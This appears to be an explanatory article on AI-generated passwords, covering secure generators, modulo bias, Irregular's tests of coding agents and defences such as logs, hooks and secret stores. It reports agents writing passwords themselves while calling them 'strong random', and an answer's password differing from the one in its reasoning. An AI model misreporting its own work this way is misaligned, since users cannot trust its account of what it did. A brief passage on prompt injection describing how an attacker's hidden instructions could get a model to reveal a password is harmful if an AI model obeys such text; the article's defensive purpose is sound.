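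In one comparison, Misaki and Akiba gave the model seeds of 24 printable characters that a program had picked at random. Such a string has about 158 bits of entropy if a cryptographic generator produces it. Someone who has that string to paste into the prompt already has a stronger password than any 16-character one the model could calculate from it.

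## Getting the password from a random generator instead

If the randomness has to come from outside the model, the model has no useful part in choosing the characters. A password manager generates passwords without a language model. A chatbot or coding agent can get the same result by running a short command that picks the characters using the operating system's cryptographic random generator, whose output nobody can feasibly predict.

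In Python, three lines are enough:

```python
import secrets, string
alphabet = string.ascii_letters + string.digits + "!#$%&*@^"
print("".join(secrets.choice(alphabet) for _ in range(16)))
```

The alphabet has 70 characters, the same number as Irregular's. `secrets.choice` gets random bits from the operating system and uses them to pick one character. The last line does this 16 times and joins the results. Every character has a probability of 1/70 at every position, so the password has the full 98 bits of entropy, whichever model wrote the command.

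### From bytes to characters

The operating system supplies randomness in bytes, and each byte is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 255. A programmer who writes the next step by hand might number the characters from 0 to 69, divide each byte by 70 and use the remainder (programmers call this taking the byte modulo 70). The trouble is that 256 isn't a multiple of 70:

$$256 = 3 \times 70 + 46.$$

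Each remainder from 0 to 45 comes from four byte values, but each remainder from 46 to 69 comes from only three. With the alphabet above, the letters a to z and A to T would each have a probability of 4/256, or 1.56%. The letters U to Z, the digits and the symbols would each have a probability of 3/256, or 1.17%.

To avoid this, the program discards any byte of 210 or more and draws another. The remaining 210 values divide evenly among the 70 characters, three to each. If the generator returns 203, 17, 241 and 88, for example, the program divides 203 by 70 and gets a remainder of 63, which stands for `#`. The next byte, 17, stands for `r`. The program discards 241, which would otherwise have become an `F`. Dividing 88 by 70 leaves a remainder of 18, which stands for `s`, so the password begins `#rs`. The program discards about 18% of bytes, so a 16-character password takes 19.5 bytes on average.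 `secrets.choice` discards values itself, so the three-line version doesn't have the bias.

The bias does little harm here. Sixteen characters chosen the careless way still have 97.9 bits of Shannon entropy and 96 bits of min-entropy, compared with 98.1 bits for both when every character is equally likely. The passwords in the Claude list have a min-entropy of about 1.5 bits.

Oesch and Ruoti may have found the same mistake in a real product, the password manager RoboForm. In its passwords, capitals other than `Z` appeared more often than lowercase letters, and `Z`, `z` and `9` appeared least often. They suspect a modulo step caused this, but that is a guess based on the output.

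The command `openssl rand -base64 12` avoids the problem in a different way. It generates 12 random bytes, or 96 bits, and splits them into 16 groups of six bits. Each group has 64 possible values, and each value corresponds to one of the 64 characters in the base64 alphabet. The only symbols in that alphabet are `+` and `/`, and about 60% of these passwords contain neither, so websites that require a symbol will reject them. Adding a fixed `!` to the end meets that requirement and keeps all 96 bits of randomness.

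Password managers can also generate weak passwords if the length is set too short. When Oesch and Ruoti tested them, most kept the last settings as the new default, so someone who shortened a password to meet one website's limit could keep getting short ones. At 18 characters, the length Oesch and Ruoti recommend against offline attacks, a manager is unlikely to produce a password as weak as Bitwarden's `d@rKn3s5`, which the Dropbox meter estimated could be guessed within about 13,000 tries.

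### When coding agents used the generator

Coding agents can run any of these commands, and Irregular tested whether they do. Its basic request was again "Please generate a password."

| Agent | Model | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | Usually wrote the password itself, sometimes ran `openssl rand` |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | Usually ran `openssl rand` or something similar |
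| Gemini-CLI | Gemini 3 Flash | Usually ran `openssl rand` |
| Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | Sometimes used a secure generator, several times wrote the password itself |

When the prompt was "Please suggest a password", Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the password themselves. A person could easily write "suggest" without expecting the choice of verb to matter.

Some of the models' written reasoning shows how this happens. Opus 4.5 classed the request as simple and needing no tools, and its answer didn't mention that it had made up the password. GPT-5.2-Codex, an earlier Codex model, planned in one run to generate the password "locally, without external tools". It also planned to confirm the details with the user, but asked only about length and character types. In another run, the password in its answer differed from the one in its reasoning.

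A model can also write the password itself during a larger job, when the developer may not know that a password is involved. Some agents, asked to "set up a secure MariaDB server" (MariaDB is a database program), often generated the password properly. When asked to set up the server and then configure a root user, they sometimes wrote the password themselves. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, also wrote its own password when it registered an account on the forum Hacker News.

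These are examples, and Irregular doesn't report how many times it ran each request or how often each result occurred, so we can't use the table to rank the agents. The effect of a single word is also uncertain, because an agent that "usually" uses a tool will sometimes not use it under the same wording. However, two agents changed in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A proper test would repeat each request many times. Even if an agent ran the right command in 20 runs out of 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

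### Does tool use make the problem trivial?

Many people who read about the weakness thought tools would soon make it irrelevant. In the comments on *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (Schneier, 2026), Patrick Gill pointed out that models used to be bad at arithmetic too, and asked how long it would be before a good one got its randomness from the operating system. Chris Drake wrote that models already create perfect passwords because they use a tool, and that his had used `rand()` and `openssl rand` without being asked.

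The fix is easy once the agent runs the right command, but an agent that can run it may not do so, as the runs with GPT-5.3-Codex show. That model had a command line and was working at its highest reasoning setting.

The command also has to use a generator that is safe for passwords, and of Drake's two examples only `openssl rand` does. In C and several other languages, `rand()` is an ordinary pseudorandom generator, which is not safe for this purpose. Trail of Bits' *Provisioning cloud infrastructure the wrong way, but faster* (2024) describes the same fault in earlier models. The security company asked ChatGPT and Claude to help set up servers with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud systems from configuration files. Both put fixed passwords in the files. When asked for random ones, ChatGPT wrote a list itself, although it could have run code. When asked for a program to generate passwords,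 both used Python's `random` module instead of `secrets`.

On current systems, Python takes the seed for `random` from the operating system if it can. Trail of Bits therefore overstates the danger when it writes that Python uses the current time, which would let an attacker easily list every password such a program might have produced in the past year. The module is still the wrong choice, because anyone who sees about 20,000 bits of its output can work out its internal state and predict the rest. One password reveals far less than that, but the weakness could matter to a company that creates accounts in bulk, and Trail of Bits wanted the program for creating multiple accounts.

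The severity of the problem now depends on how often agents skip the generator or choose a bad one, and there seem to be no published figures on this for agents released since Irregular's tests. Claude Code did better with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, so later models may have improved further. Results on security in general are less encouraging. Endor Labs, which sells code security tools, scored Codex with GPT-6 Astra at 82.1% for working code but only 34.1% for secure code. That benchmark isn't about passwords, and an agent could do badly on it while always calling `openssl rand` to generate them.

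Google and Anthropic declined to comment to Sky News, according to the copy of its report on Gaydio, which says only that Sky had contacted OpenAI. Gizmodo had received no reply from any of the three companies when it published its article. None of them appears to have made a public statement about password generation since. Irregular's co-founder Dan Lahav wants them to instruct their models to use a tool to generate passwords, as a person would use a calculator, and Irregular also asks them to train the models to do this by default.

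### Checking where a password came from

Users can check that a password came from a random generator by finding the command that the agent ran and comparing its output with the password in use. The model's own description of the password is not evidence. In its reasoning, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex described a password it had written itself as a "strong random password".

Claude Code keeps a log of each session under `~/.claude/projects/`, which makes it fairly easy to check where a password came from. According to Anthropic's documentation, the log includes the output of commands. If the password first appears in the output of `openssl rand` or of a script that uses `secrets`, the generator chose it. If it first appears in text the model wrote, including a command such as `echo "G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w" > password.txt`, the model chose it. Claude Code deletes these logs after 30 days by default,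 so an older password may have no record.

The next step is to search the code for fixed credentials. Good places to start are `.env` files, Terraform files and the configuration files for Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Useful search words include `password`, `secret` and `api_key`. Fallback values are easy to miss. One web service among Irregular's examples read its access key from the server's settings, but if nobody had set one, it used this:

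`sk-metrics-4f8a9c2e1b7d3f6a0e5c8b9d`

The service would work normally with that key, so the owner might never notice. The part after `sk-metrics-` uses only the digits and the letters a to f, as random hexadecimal would, but digits and letters alternate all the way through, which would happen in about one random string in 18 million. The first ten digits are 0 to 9 in a scrambled order, and the letters run through a to f twice, scrambled each time.

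Automatic scanners can help with the search. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* explains that its scanner finds keys with a known format by matching patterns, and uses AI to look for passwords, which have no fixed format. Such scans are worth running on any code an agent helped write. SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* reports GitGuardian's finding that 3.2% of public commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked a secret in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The projects may differ in other ways, so Claude Code may not explain the whole gap.

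Any password that a model wrote needs replacing. Lahav advises ordinary users to do this immediately, and Irregular tells security teams to replace any password that a model may have written. That is sensible when the origin is unclear, because changing a password takes little effort and nobody can tell for certain from the old one whether a model wrote it. Changing the configuration file may not be enough, though. The standard Docker packages for MariaDB and MySQL read the password setting only when they first create the database, so the old password keeps working until someone changes it inside the database.

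### Written instructions and technical controls

Most coding agents start a session by reading a file of standing instructions, usually called `AGENTS.md`, or `CLAUDE.md` for Claude Code. A developer can add a line telling the agent to get every password from `openssl rand` and never to write one itself. This takes a minute and should help with requests that say "suggest" or don't mention a password at all. But Anthropic's documentation describes these files as "context, not enforced configuration", so the agent may not follow them. Irregular recommends them only as a supplement to technical controls that block or override passwords written by agents.

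Claude Code's hooks can serve as such a control. A hook is a user-supplied script that the program runs at a fixed point, and Anthropic's guide lists blocking a command before it executes as one use. A hook could reject any file edit that puts an actual value after `PASSWORD=`. It couldn't reliably tell good passwords from bad ones, for the same reason that a strength meter can't, so it would have to reject them all and make the agent refer to a password stored elsewhere. It also wouldn't catch a password that the model suggests in conversation, because the model isn't using a tool that the hook could block.

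GitGuardian recommends its own ready-made scanner, which connects to the hooks of Claude Code and Cursor. It scans for exposed secrets, including passwords, whether or not they are easy to guess.

It is better for the set-up process to create the password than to ask the agent for one. Terraform's `random_password` resource does this with a cryptographic generator when Terraform builds the system. A team can also keep a short script that creates every new password and have the agent call it. Either way, how the password is generated no longer depends on how somebody phrased a request, although a person still has to check that the agent used the resource or script.

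### Keeping a good password away from the model

A random password can still leak if the model sees it. GitGuardian points out that a password from an AI service has already travelled over the network, that the provider has seen it, and that the agent may have saved it in a local log. Claude Code keeps such a log, which helps with checking, but Anthropic's documentation warns that it is unencrypted and records any credential a command prints.

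Another reader of Schneier's post, signing as "jm", thought this was a deeper problem than generating weak passwords. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent later reads. If the password is in the text the model is working from, those instructions may get the model to reveal it.

The simplest precaution is to send the generator's output straight to a file:

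`openssl rand -base64 12 > db_password`

The log then shows that the agent ran the right command but doesn't contain the password, as long as the agent never opens the file. Claude Code's permission rules can block it from reading files that hold credentials.

Several companies now sell or give away tools that do this for passwords in a secure store. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* describes one that combines both kinds of safeguard. It gives the agent written guidance to use a placeholder, which a separate program replaces with the real password when a command runs, and a hook blocks attempts to fetch the password directly. The password manager 1Password has similar arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's help page explains that 1Password can fill in a login on a web page after the user approves it, without the password reaching Claude. SiliconANGLE's *1Password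 extends OpenAI collaboration with Codex MCP server for just-in-time credential access* (2026) reports a version for Codex that supplies passwords to programs as they run and keeps them out of the code and the model's input.

Password managers such as 1Password protect a stored password from exposure, but they don't make it harder to guess. A password written by a language model still needs replacing, even if it is saved in one.
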